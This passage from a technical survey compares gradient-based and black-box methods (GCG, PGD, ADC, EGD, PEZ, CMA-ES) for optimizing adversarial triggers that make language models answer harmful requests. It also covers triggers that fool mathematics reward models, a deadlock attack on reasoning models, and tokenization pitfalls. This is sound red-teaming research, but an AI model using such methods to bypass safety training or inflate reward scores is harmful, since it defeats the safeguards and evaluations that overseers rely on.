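ADC+ also succeeded on 26.5% of 200 requests against a version of Zephyr that its developers had trained to resist token-level attacks. GCG's success rate on this model was 0%, so a test with GCG alone would have been misleading.

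### Multiplying probabilities instead of projecting them

Exponentiated gradient descent, or EGD, needs no separate search for the nearest point on the simplex. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, store the probabilities and update them by

$$p_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_j \exp(-\eta\, G_j)}{\sum_v p_v \exp(-\eta\, G_v)}$$

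where *η* sets the size of the step. The exponential is always positive, so no probability becomes negative, and the division makes them add up to 1. A token with a low probability can recover more easily than in a softmax search. If its odds double at every step, it needs only 20 steps to go from one in a million to roughly even.

Like PGD, EGD rounds after every step and records the trigger with the lowest real loss. The paper proves that the basic version converges to a point where the gradient of the relaxed loss is zero, provided that the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. The proof does not cover the version used in the experiments, which adds the Adam optimizer.

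More importantly, convergence on the relaxed problem doesn't guarantee a good trigger. In the two-token example, suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for +1 and 0.4 for −1, so the gradients are 0.4 and −0.4. With *η* = 0.5, one update gives 0.501 and 0.499, which is almost exactly the equal mix, where the gap is largest.

Biswas and colleagues report that the relaxation error stayed large even with PGD's entropy projection, so they add two terms to the loss. A follow-up, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), explains that the first term encourages spread-out probabilities and the second encourages concentrated ones. In the experiments, the largest probability at each position rose considerably when both terms were present.

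The printed formula doesn't explain this effect. Its two terms have equal weight, and their sum is the same for a single token as for an equal mix of any number of tokens. The sum is lower for uneven mixes, so if anything the terms favour uneven mixes over a single token. The program may weight the terms differently from the formula.

The table compares three methods on 200 harmful requests per model. Two judge models had to agree that a reply was harmful, and one of them had to give it a score above 5.

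| Model | GCG | PGD | EGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% |
| MPT-7B | 43.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% |

EGD had the highest rate on every model, although its leads over GCG on Falcon and MPT were small enough to be due to chance. With a stricter threshold of 10, GCG was ahead on MPT.

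PGD did worse than GCG on four of the five models, which seems to contradict Geisler and colleagues. But Biswas and colleagues gave all methods the same number of steps. In Geisler and colleagues' experiment, PGD completed 94 steps in the time GCG needed for one, so an equal number of steps removes PGD's main advantage. Biswas and colleagues also had to write their own version of PGD, since its code wasn't public. (The shared tests of Ben-Tov and Sharif and *Claudini* come up in the comparison under equal compute.)

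The median loss in the EGD runs fell almost to zero within 200 steps on every model, yet the success rate on Llama-2 was only 20.5%. If the loss was measured on the token mixes, rounding them to real tokens probably reversed much of the drop. If it was measured on real tokens, the models must often have produced the target opening without going on to give a harmful answer.

### Tricking reward models for mathematics

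In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) apply the relaxation to process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of writing text. Developers use these grades to train other models to reason. They searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

Tiwari and colleagues use noisy softmax mixes, as GBDA does, but keep the temperature constant. They add a penalty on entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and increase the penalty's weight during the search to push each position towards a single token. The table shows the average scores of eight solutions with different numbers of added tokens.

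| Reward model | None | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

On the smaller Skywork model, the score rose as the entropy fell, so pushing the mixes towards single tokens did not prevent the attack. The same 100 tokens also raised the score from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions from the following year's competition. The gains were small on the larger Skywork model, and the added tokens lowered the score on Qwen.

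Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Qwen resists optimization entirely. They suggest that this is because Qwen scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so raising one step's score may lower another's. Skywork uses the score of the last step. The tokens were also in different positions, at the end of the solution for Skywork but between the question and the solution for Qwen.

Another possible explanation is that the search failed. With a single added token, a program could test every token in the vocabulary. Some of them, perhaps a space or a line break, would probably leave Qwen's score near 0.658, but the search ended at 0.355. A search that misses these tokens can't show that the model is robust. Comparing the scores before and after rounding would show whether the relaxed search failed or the discretization gap caused the result.

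The models clearly reacted differently to this search, but eight solutions and one random seed are too few to estimate how large the differences are in general. The results also can't show that larger models are safer, since only Skywork comes in two sizes.

### The argument for relaxation

The case for searching over probabilities rests on two premises:

1. The relaxed problem is easier than choosing tokens directly.
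2. A good solution to the relaxed problem is still good after rounding.

In one sense, the first premise must be true. The simplex contains every real token, so the lowest loss among mixes can't be higher than the lowest loss among real triggers. But a lower minimum isn't necessarily easier to find, and in the two-token example it is lower only because it is at a mix that doesn't correspond to any real token.

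Some evidence suggests that the relaxed problem is also easier to search. Geisler and colleagues found that PGD sometimes needed many steps to improve on its best real trigger, and concluded that effective real prompts are much harder to find than relaxed ones. But the relaxed problem is still hard. Hu and colleagues describe it as full of poor local minima, and ADC runs 16 searches from different starting points to avoid them. ADC also relies on momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Without momentum, its success rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to the limit on the number of tokens, which makes the gradient at any single point less useful, so the relaxation may not be the only cause.

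The second premise is false without a remedy for the gap. Hu and colleagues found that the loss rises sharply if the program simply rounds the relaxed solution. But remedies for the gap tend to weaken the first premise, because they rule out or penalise the mixes that made the problem easier. A strong enough remedy leaves only the corners of the simplex, so the search is choosing between tokens again.

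A gradually increasing penalty doesn't avoid this conflict. In the two-token example, let *p* be the probability of +1 and add *λ* times the Gini index to the loss:

$$(2p - 1)^2 + 2\lambda\, p(1 - p) = 1 - (4 - 2\lambda)\, p(1 - p)$$

When *λ* is below 2, the equal mix is still the best solution. Above 2, it is the worst, and the search moves towards whichever token happens to be slightly ahead. Increasing *λ* slowly doesn't help the search choose the better token if the relaxed solution contains no information about which token is better.

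However, PGD, ADC and EGD don't need the second premise in full. They test real tokens after every step, so only one of the many rounded triggers needs to be good. With 16 starting points and up to 5,000 steps from each, ADC can test 80,000 real triggers for one request. The relaxation therefore supplies candidates, much as the gradient does for GCG's shortlist. The success of ADC+ on exact strings suggests that these candidates can be useful even when they fail, because GCG can often turn the best of them into a trigger that works.

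## Searching over embedding vectors and converting back to tokens

A search can also ignore the vocabulary while it optimizes and store a free vector of real numbers at each position. Embeddings in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token trigger takes 81,920 numbers, compared with 640,000 for a table of token probabilities. A free vector can lie anywhere in the embedding space, including far from every token, whereas a mixture of tokens always lies between their embeddings.

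### Decoding to the nearest token

The usual decoding map replaces each vector *v* with the token whose embedding is closest:

$$D(v) = \arg\min_{j} \lVert e_j - v \rVert$$

In the toy vocabulary, the vector (0.6, 0.9) decodes to *blue* because that is the nearest token, at a distance of 0.61. The next nearest is *red*, at 0.98.

The result depends on how the program measures closeness. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, instead choose the token whose embedding has the largest dot product with the vector. By that rule (0.6, 0.9) decodes to *green*, because the dot product favours long embeddings. No vector decodes to *blue*, because the embedding of *blue* lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so a search using this rule could never produce a trigger containing *blue*.

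Nearest-token decoding divides the space into cells, one for each token, and every vector in a cell decodes to its token. The encoding is therefore extremely redundant. Khashabi and colleagues prove that infinitely many vectors decode to each token under any true distance measure. The encoding's locality is uneven, like that of a rounded table of probabilities, because small changes to a vector alter the text only near a cell boundary.

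### When the nearest token is the wrong one

Suppose a trigger has one position, each embedding has two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the loss is 10*x*² + *y*². The best vector is the origin, with a loss of 0. The vocabulary has two tokens, *near* at (0.3, 0) and *far* at (0, 0.5).

| Token | Distance from the best vector | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| *near* | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| *far* | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Decoding picks *near*, although its loss is more than three times as high, because distance weights all directions equally while this loss rises ten times as fast along *x* as along *y*.

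The gradient can't correct the choice, because it is zero at the best vector. What matters there is the curvature. For a small move *δ* away from a minimum, the loss rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A decoder that ranked tokens by this quantity would choose *far*. But for a 20-token trigger on Llama-2-7B, *H* has 81,920 rows and as many columns, and the formula is only reliable close to the minimum. Real tokens may be too far away for it to help.

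### Projecting at every step, and PEZ

Projecting once at the end is the simplest procedure. In the example, gradient descent from *near* with a step size of 0.05 reaches the origin, the best possible vector, in a single step. Projection then returns *near*, so the trigger has not improved.

The program could instead project after every step and continue from the token it lands on:

$$P_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(P_t - \gamma\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(P_t)\big)$$

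Here *P* holds the vectors, *γ* is the step size and Proj moves each vector to the nearest token embedding. With *γ* = 0.05, this fails too, because each step takes the search from *near* to the origin and the projection then returns it to *near*.

A little algebra shows why. If *e* is the current token's embedding and *g* the gradient there, the token nearest to *e* − *γg* is the one with the lowest value of

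$$g \cdot (e' - e) + \frac{\lVert e' - e \rVert^2}{2\gamma}$$

This is the first-order estimate used by GCG plus a penalty on squared distance, and a larger step size *γ* weakens the penalty. The current token always scores 0, so the search moves only if another token scores below 0. Suppose the search starts at *near*. When *γ* is 0.05, *far* scores −1.8 + 3.4 = 1.6, so the search stays at *near*. When *γ* is 0.1, *far* scores −1.8 + 1.7 = −0.1, so the search moves to *far* and stays there. When *γ* is above 0.34, the search jumps back and forth between the two tokens forever.

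In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) report this kind of sensitivity in two methods that project at every step, FluentPrompt and a gradient-descent version of AutoPrompt. They warn that the vectors can stagnate if the nearest tokens are far away and the step size is poorly tuned. They tried step sizes of 1, 3 and 10 for these methods, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for their own method, PEZ.

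PEZ keeps the continuous vectors and uses the projected tokens only to compute the gradient:

1. Start with the embeddings of real tokens as the stored vectors.
2. Find the token nearest to each stored vector, without overwriting the vector.
3. Run the model on these tokens and compute the gradient of the loss at their embeddings.
4. Multiply the gradient by the step size and subtract it from the stored vectors.
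5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then project once more and return the tokens.

In symbols, the update is

$$P_{t+1} = P_t - \gamma\, \nabla \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(P_t)\big)$$

Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, such as −1 and 1. These networks train better if the program keeps a continuous copy of each weight, so that small changes can add up until the rounded weight flips.

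The table follows PEZ through the example with the same step size of 0.05.

| Step | Stored vector | Nearest token | Token's loss | Gradient at the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0) | *near* | 0.9 | (6, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | *near* | 0.9 | (6, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0) | *far* | 0.25 | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (−0.3, −0.05) | *near* | 0.9 | (6, 0) |
| 5 | (−0.6, −0.05) | *far* | 0.25 | (0, 1) |

At step 2, PEZ is at the best vector and does not stop, because the gradient at *near* isn't zero. One step later it reaches *far*. The stored vector is a running total of past gradients and determines which token PEZ tests next. After that step, it drifts away from both tokens, so it isn't a good solution itself.

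In this example, PEZ keeps switching between *far* and *near*. In the long run it is on *far* for about 78% of its steps, so the final projection could return either. A program can avoid depending on where the search stops by recording the best trigger it has tested, as PGD and EGD do. Wen and colleagues did something similar in their classification experiments, scoring the prompt on held-out examples every 100 steps to decide when to stop.

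A step of PEZ needs only one forward and one backward pass, while a step of GCG in its standard form scores 512 candidates. But PEZ never compares alternatives by their true loss. Like HotFlip's faster version, it can also change many positions at once, regardless of epistasis. (How PEZ performs against other trigger searches comes up in the comparison under equal compute.)

### Vectors that decode to unrelated text

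Khashabi and colleagues tested how weak the connection between a vector and its decoded text can be in a real model. They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification tasks, such as judging film reviews. For each task, they optimized a prompt made of free vectors while penalizing its distance from the embeddings of a chosen text. The 62 texts were unrelated to the tasks. About half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a large collection.

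The vectors usually decoded to the chosen text almost word for word, with an average overlap of at least 94% on four tasks and 86% on the fifth. Accuracy was on average only about 1.5% lower, in relative terms, than with unconstrained vectors. One prompt for sorting film reviews into five grades decoded exactly to a line of C++ code, and its accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as the 50.3% average without the constraint. Accuracy was no better when the vectors had to decode to a correct description of the task, with an average loss of 1.6%.

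These results show that good vectors exist close to almost any text. A search that starts from a real trigger can therefore reach a low loss without leaving the cells it started in, in which case projection returns the starting trigger. The results don't show that an ordinary search ends up with such misleading vectors, because the penalty deliberately pulled the vectors towards the chosen text.

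*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), a paper on training models on a sequence of tasks, uses a method that shifts the embeddings of the input text. When the researchers converted the shifted vectors back to tokens using cosine similarity, they recovered the original tokens, even though the shifts had substantially changed the vectors.

The effect seems to grow with model size. The loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that deeper networks can turn small differences in their input into large differences in output. But four models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. The effect was weaker for very short prompts. With four tokens, the overlap with the chosen text fell below 60%.

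### Experiments on failed projection

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimized a single vector that kept a reasoning model from finishing its answers. They wanted a token with the same effect, so they tried several ways of making a vector keep its effect when projected to a token. Most of the tests used one model with 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Replacing the vector with the nearest token typically returned the loss to its level before the search.

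One test looked at the vectors between two solutions. The researchers optimized two vectors from different random seeds, *e₁* and *e₂*, and measured the loss along the line between them:

$$e(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, e_1 + \alpha\, e_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The loss stayed low near both ends of the line between the two solutions, so each solution could tolerate small changes. After projection to the nearest tokens, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the nearest token is farther away than a vector can move without losing its effect.

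They therefore tried to increase the vector's tolerance by adding Gaussian noise at every step (Gaussian smoothing). The search still reached a low loss when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the spread of the numbers in the model's own embeddings, but projection failed at every noise level.

This is surprising if tolerance depends only on distance. The model's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so noise of this size moves a vector by about 12.8 in total, while a typical embedding is only about 1.3 long. One explanation is that the noise is spread over all directions and moves the vector only about 0.2 in any particular one. Projection moves it in a single direction, along which the loss may rise steeply, as it does along *x* in the toy example. Another explanation is that the search made the vector very long, so the noise was small in comparison. This would also have moved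 the vector further from every token. Reporting the vector's length and its distance to the nearest token would help distinguish these explanations.

Finally, the researchers projected the vector to a token every 300 steps during the search and continued from that token. The loss jumped after each projection and then fell again, but the jumps didn't get smaller over time. Using other distance measures or reducing the number of dimensions before projecting didn't solve the problem. With a trigger of ten vectors, the loss fell faster after each projection, but the jumps remained large.

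These tests don't rule out PEZ. PEZ computes every gradient at real tokens, whereas this search could move away from them for 300 steps between projections. If the run had the standard length of 1,000 steps, it included only three projections.

The tests also don't show whether any single token had the desired effect. Testing the whole vocabulary, here about 128,000 tokens, could have settled this, as with the single tokens added for the reward models. If no token worked, no decoding rule could have succeeded, and the search needed a longer trigger. Otherwise, the nearest-token rule caused the failure.

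### Black-box search with token space projection

A tester without access to the model's gradients can also search over embedding vectors, as long as the program converts them to text before querying the model. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) calls this conversion token space projection. An optimizer proposes a vector for each position in the prompt, and the program replaces each vector with the nearest allowed token. The model then generates several outputs from the prompt, and the optimizer receives their average loss.

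The program always scores a real prompt, so there is no discretization gap. But the loss is flat across vectors that decode to the same prompt and jumps where the decoded prompt changes, and many proposals may decode to a prompt the program has already tested. To ban certain words, the program leaves them out of the projection.

The embeddings can come from a different model than the one under test. In their experiments on Vicuna-13B, Maus and colleagues used 128-dimensional embeddings from a small BERT model, which reduced a six-token prompt to 768 numbers. Using another model's embeddings makes the method usable on closed models, but it assumes that tokens close together in one model have similar effects in another.

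Two optimizers were tested, Square Attack and TuRBO. Square Attack adds noise to a random tenth of the numbers in the embedding vectors and keeps the best result. TuRBO is a form of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the prompts tested so far and uses it to predict which vectors are worth testing next. TuRBO only considers vectors inside a box around the best one found so far. The box doubles in size after a run of successes and halves after a run of failures.

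The goal in the main experiments was to find four-token prompts that make Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draw a chosen class of object, such as a violin. A search succeeded if a separate classifier ranked that class first for at least three of five images.

| Allowed tokens | Target classes | TuRBO | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 specific | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| All | 150 broad | 42.0% | 12.7% |
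| None closely related to the class | 12 specific | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| None closely related to the class | 20 broad | 60.0% | 0.0% |

Banning related words appears to help only because Maus and colleagues chose the classes in the last two rows from those on which a search had already succeeded. The comparison between columns is fairer because both optimizers used the same encoding and the same query limits. TuRBO's large lead therefore came from the search rule.

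Neither optimizer did well in absolute terms. The 400 specific classes all had single-token names, so the search could have used the name itself. Yet TuRBO found a prompt with a lower loss than both the name alone and "a picture of a" followed by the name for only 36.8% of these classes. For the rest, it failed to beat at least one of these simple prompts in up to 5,000 tests.

The only comparison with a search on tokens comes from a different task, making Vicuna write improbable text. Maus and colleagues' baseline there draws tokens at random, without using earlier results. As with *DeRAG*, a fair test of the encoding would need a search that swaps tokens in the best prompt found so far, with the same number of queries.

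### Why dimension limits gradient-free search

Four tokens with 768 numbers each make a 3,072-dimensional search space, which Maus and colleagues describe as far too large for traditional Bayesian optimisation. In a space with *n* dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves about 1/√*n* along the direction in which the loss falls fastest. That is 0.71 in two dimensions but 0.018 in 3,072. A gradient gives this direction, whereas a gradient-free search has to infer it from many scores.

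The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, tries to infer which directions are useful. It stores a Gaussian distribution, a cloud of possible solutions, and draws each new candidate from it:

$$z_i \sim m + \sigma\, \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

Here *m* is the centre of the cloud, *σ* its overall size and *C* the covariance matrix, which describes its shape. After scoring a generation, the algorithm moves *m* towards the best candidates, stretches the cloud along directions that led to improvements and adjusts *σ*. For the loss 10*x*² + *y*², the cloud tends to become about three times as wide along *y* as along *x*. Its shape then reflects the fact that moves along *y* raise the loss less than equal moves along *x*, which nearest-token decoding ignores.

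Learning the shape gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. *C* has 125,250 distinct entries at 500 dimensions but 1.3 billion at 51,200, which is far more than a few thousand scores could determine.

### Short codes and random projections

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, get around this by searching over a short latent code. They wanted a prompt of 50 vectors for RoBERTa-large, with 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 in all. CMA-ES searches over only 500 numbers, *z*, and a fixed rule expands them into the full prompt:

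$$p = p_0 + A z$$

The starting prompt *p₀* usually consists of the embeddings of random tokens, and *A* is a matrix of random numbers that stays the same throughout the search. Each generation has 20 candidates, so the budget of 8,000 queries allows 400 generations.

Searching a random 500-dimensional slice of the full space works only if the slice contains a good prompt. Suppose the full space has three dimensions and the loss depends only on the first coordinate. The best solutions then form a plane, and a random line almost always crosses it, so a code with a single number is enough. But if the loss depends on all three coordinates and has one best point, a random line will almost certainly miss it. Similarly, a 500-number code should be enough if the loss depends on at most 500 directions and the solution isn't too far from the starting prompt.

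Sun and colleagues call the number of dimensions needed for a satisfactory solution the intrinsic dimensionality. They cite earlier research in which tuning a few hundred numbers gave RoBERTa 90% of the performance of training the whole model. In their own tests with codes of 100 to 1,000 numbers, 200 worked best for classifying film reviews and 500 for news articles, which also fits the assumption that the intrinsic dimensionality is low. They conclude that 100 numbers are often too few to contain a good solution, while 1,000 may produce prompts that work less well on new examples.

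With 16 training examples per class, Black-Box Tuning, which searches with CMA-ES, averaged 73.0% over seven tasks, compared with 63.5% for gradient-based prompt tuning and 62.6% for handwritten prompts. In a separate test with more examples, gradient descent lowered the training loss faster than CMA-ES, so the higher average doesn't mean that CMA-ES searches better. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient descent overfits the small training sets, and that CMA-ES avoids this by exploring more widely.

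Bayesian optimisation can also work with latent codes, as in GASP, a method that combines it with a language model to produce readable triggers.

### Where evidence from prompt tuning does not carry over

Black-Box Tuning is a form of prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by optimizing vectors placed before the input. The vectors go directly into the model, so they don't have to be converted to text. Some attacks on models with open weights also skip this conversion, but a tester looking for a trigger that someone could type needs real tokens.

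The argument for random projections is that good vectors can fill large, connected regions, which a random slice is likely to cross. This doesn't apply to real triggers, because their embeddings are isolated points. The slice passes through the starting prompt, where *z* is zero, and almost certainly through no other real trigger, so the search can reach other triggers only by rounding. Low intrinsic dimensionality doesn't guarantee that rounding produces a good trigger. Local edits are also difficult, because changing any one of the 500 numbers in *z* moves all 50 vectors.

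Wen and colleagues compared vectors and tokens on GPT-2 Large, using prompts ten positions long. With a fixed template and no optimized prompt, the model classified 80.8% of film reviews correctly. Unconstrained vectors raised this to 93.4%, and tokens found by PEZ raised it to 88.1%. On news articles, accuracy was 58.3% with the template alone, 92.8% with vectors and 77.1% with tokens. On both tasks, the tokens achieved a little over half the improvement that the vectors did. The remaining gap is an upper limit on the accuracy lost by requiring text, since PEZ may have missed better tokens.

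Free vectors sometimes perform worse than real tokens. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues optimized prompts to match a given image according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text, and then gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion. On one set of images, the similarity between the original and generated images was 0.70 for eight tokens found by PEZ and 0.41 for eight free vectors. The vectors transferred poorly even though, according to the researchers, the two models share a text encoder. A low loss on the model used for the search can therefore be a worse guide to performance on other models when the search produces free vectors instead of real tokens.

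## When one text has several token sequences

Many of the searches described so far output a list of token IDs. A chat service that receives the trigger as text may split it into different tokens, because most texts can be tokenized in more than one way.

Suppose a vocabulary contains a five-letter word and every shorter string of letters inside it. The word has four gaps between its letters, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary, so 2⁴ = 16 token sequences decode to the same word. Real vocabularies lack many of these shorter strings. Even so, the number of possible sequences generally grows exponentially with the length of the text, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?*

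A tokenizer normally encodes a given text as the same token sequence every time. Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large collection of text into bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The result is the text's canonical tokenization, and all other sequences that decode to the same text are non-canonical. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer encodes as *p* + *enguin*, so *peng* + *uin* is non-canonical.

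### The round trip from IDs to text and back

A list of token IDs *a* survives a text interface only if decoding it and encoding the result returns the same list:

$$\mathrm{tok}(\mathrm{dec}(a)) = a$$

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) applies this condition to a GCG search for a harmless kind of trigger, a prefix that makes a model prefer the original version of an edited fact.

The following toy example, with invented probabilities, shows what can happen without the condition. Suppose the vocabulary contains *sun*, *flower* and *sunflower*, and a search for a trigger that makes the model say "blue" finds the two-token sequence *sun* + *flower*.

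| What the tester sends | What the model receives | Probability of "blue" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | *sun*, *flower* | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Text | *sunflower* | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The search reports a loss of 0.51, but typing the trigger can't reproduce that loss. Counting tokens doesn't always reveal the problem, because the two token sequences can have the same length. In an example from *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), the search finds *abc* + *def*, but the tokenizer splits the same text into *abcd* + *ef*.

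Text written by a language model rarely fails the round trip. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) compares models' sampled tokens with the canonical tokens for the same text. The exception was a small Qwen model answering school mathematics problems, where 4.1% of the completions differed, or 5.2% with a chat template (the fixed text that marks whose turn it is). By contrast, *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing models, reports that 56.4% of candidates from GCG runs failed the round trip. This is probably because models learn from canonical tokenizations and mostly reproduce them, while GCG picks a replacement token without checking whether it would merge with its neighbours.

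### Filtering and re-encoding candidates

A retokenization filter decodes each candidate, encodes the text again and discards the candidate if the IDs have changed. The filter needs only the tokenizer, so it takes little compute if the program runs it before the model. But it leaves the search fewer candidates to score. If 56.4% of 512 candidates fail, only 223 remain unless the search draws more.

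The filter can also block the direct route between two good triggers. Suppose *sunday* and *rainbow* are single tokens, and a search that swaps one token at a time has to get from *rain* + *day* to *sun* + *bow*. Both triggers pass the filter. Changing the first token gives *sun* + *day* and changing the second gives *rain* + *bow*, but the filter rejects both because they merge into single tokens. The search has to swap in some other token first.

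Checking the trigger by itself isn't enough, because its first or last token can merge with the surrounding text. If the prompt ends in "sun" and the trigger starts with "flower", each part passes separately but the whole input doesn't. *AdversariaLLM* therefore encodes the whole conversation at once. On 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs, this stricter filter rejected 56.4%, compared with 54.7% for the filter in nanoGCG, a popular implementation of GCG. If the stricter filter also rejects everything that nanoGCG's does, nearly 4% of the candidates that passed nanoGCG's filter were unreachable. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and the share was as high as 15% in some cases.

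*AdversariaLLM* also reports that its corrections to tokenization raised GCG's attack success rate by up to 28%. However, the corrections include fixes for misplaced spaces and end-of-turn tokens, so the filter's contribution is unclear.

A search can re-encode a candidate instead of discarding it, and score the result. The decoding map is then tok(dec(*s*)), so every score is for an input that a user can send as text. Every move is still allowed, but swapping one stored token can now change several of the tokens the model receives, or the length of the trigger. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* takes this approach and reports no noticeable effect on the success rate. This suggests that a search can still succeed with re-encoding if it scores the re-encoded text throughout, but it doesn't show that a trigger found without re-encoding would still work as text.

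In their comparison of 14 algorithms, Ben-Tov and Sharif list a retokenization filter for five, including GCG, and re-encoding for a sixth, QCG. Two others, Random Search and AdvDecoding, can work through a text interface, which rules out token sequences that no text produces. The descriptions of the remaining six mention neither a filter nor re-encoding. If those six ran unfiltered, they had more triggers to choose from, and some of their loss values may come from inputs that no text produces.

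The random-token task in *Claudini* excludes target sequences that change when decoded to text and re-encoded, but doesn't restrict the trigger in this way. This is reasonable for comparing how well algorithms minimise a loss, but a low loss on this task isn't evidence that the trigger would do as well if entered as text.

### How models respond to unusual splits of ordinary text

If models treated all tokenizations of a text alike, failing the round trip wouldn't matter. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, with three models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They either split the canonical tokens further at random or split the whole text into characters. The table shows how much of its original score each model kept on average.

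| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models evidently processed much of the text correctly, although their training hadn't included these splits. But the averages make them look more robust than they are, because many of the benchmarks are multiple choice and guessing earns some points. On one set of easy science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 48.4% with random splits, so it kept 57% of its original score. If guessing would score 25%, OLMo kept only 39% of its advantage over guessing.

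The random splits were also milder than those a token search can produce, because Zheng and colleagues only divided canonical tokens and so kept every existing boundary. For "penguin", this rules out *peng* + *uin*, which lacks the canonical boundary after *p*. In the five-letter example, if the canonical tokenization has one boundary, only seven of the 15 alternatives keep it. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) instead samples from all possible tokenizations and finds that robustness depends on the language.

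Geh and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary questions fell smoothly as tokenizations moved further from the canonical one, though they used only 15 questions. They also found that changing the tokenization without changing the text can alter a model's safety behaviour.

An unusual split can even improve performance. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes *100* + *000* + *0*. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting code into individual characters raised accuracy at choosing the code's correct description from 68.6% to 82.9%.

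Base models did much worse than instruction-tuned ones, producing garbled words such as "haviin" when given instructions split into characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model read the input as misspelt, but a base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model treats its reply as a separate turn. Varying the tokenization at random during training also makes models more robust to non-canonical splits, according to *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026).

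These results may not hold for optimized triggers. A model can still understand a question about penguins when it is split in an odd way, but a garbled trigger may work only because of its particular tokens. Melamed and colleagues found that garbled prompts were sensitive to the replacement of single tokens, which is consistent with this. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a model can keep choosing the right answer while the probability of a particular target output changes a great deal.

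### Moving a trigger to another model

Token IDs have no meaning outside their own vocabulary. In the toy vocabulary, the IDs 2 and 3 stand for *blue green*. In another model's vocabulary, 2 might be *en* and 3 might be *blue*, so the same list would decode to *enblue*. To use the trigger on that model, the tester has to decode it with the first tokenizer and encode the text with the second. The text stays the same, but the second tokenizer might split it into *blue* + *gre* + *en*. The tester also has to convert tables of probabilities and embedding vectors to text before using them on a model with another vocabulary.

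*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* describes this problem in a search that uses an open model as a stand-in for one of OpenAI's. No large open model used OpenAI's tokenizer at the time, so the program encodes each prompt twice, once for each model. Even if a prompt passes the round trip with one tokenizer, another may split it differently.

A trigger may fail on a second model because its text is split into different tokens, or because the model would respond differently even to the same tokens. Testing the trigger on another model with the original tokenizer rules out the first explanation. The number of tokens can also change, so a trigger that met a 20-token limit on one model may exceed it on another.

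Storing text avoids meaningless IDs, but the unit that the search edits still affects how the tokens change.

| Unit edited | Does it survive as text? | What another tokenizer changes | Effect of one edit on the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Not always with the same IDs | IDs and boundaries | One token changes, but re-encoding may change others |
| Word | Yes | Boundaries within words | Usually limited to that word |
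| Character | Yes | Boundaries around the same characters | Can change a whole word, or two if it removes a space |
| Byte | Only if the bytes form valid characters | Boundaries around the same bytes | As for characters, but the edit may produce invalid text |

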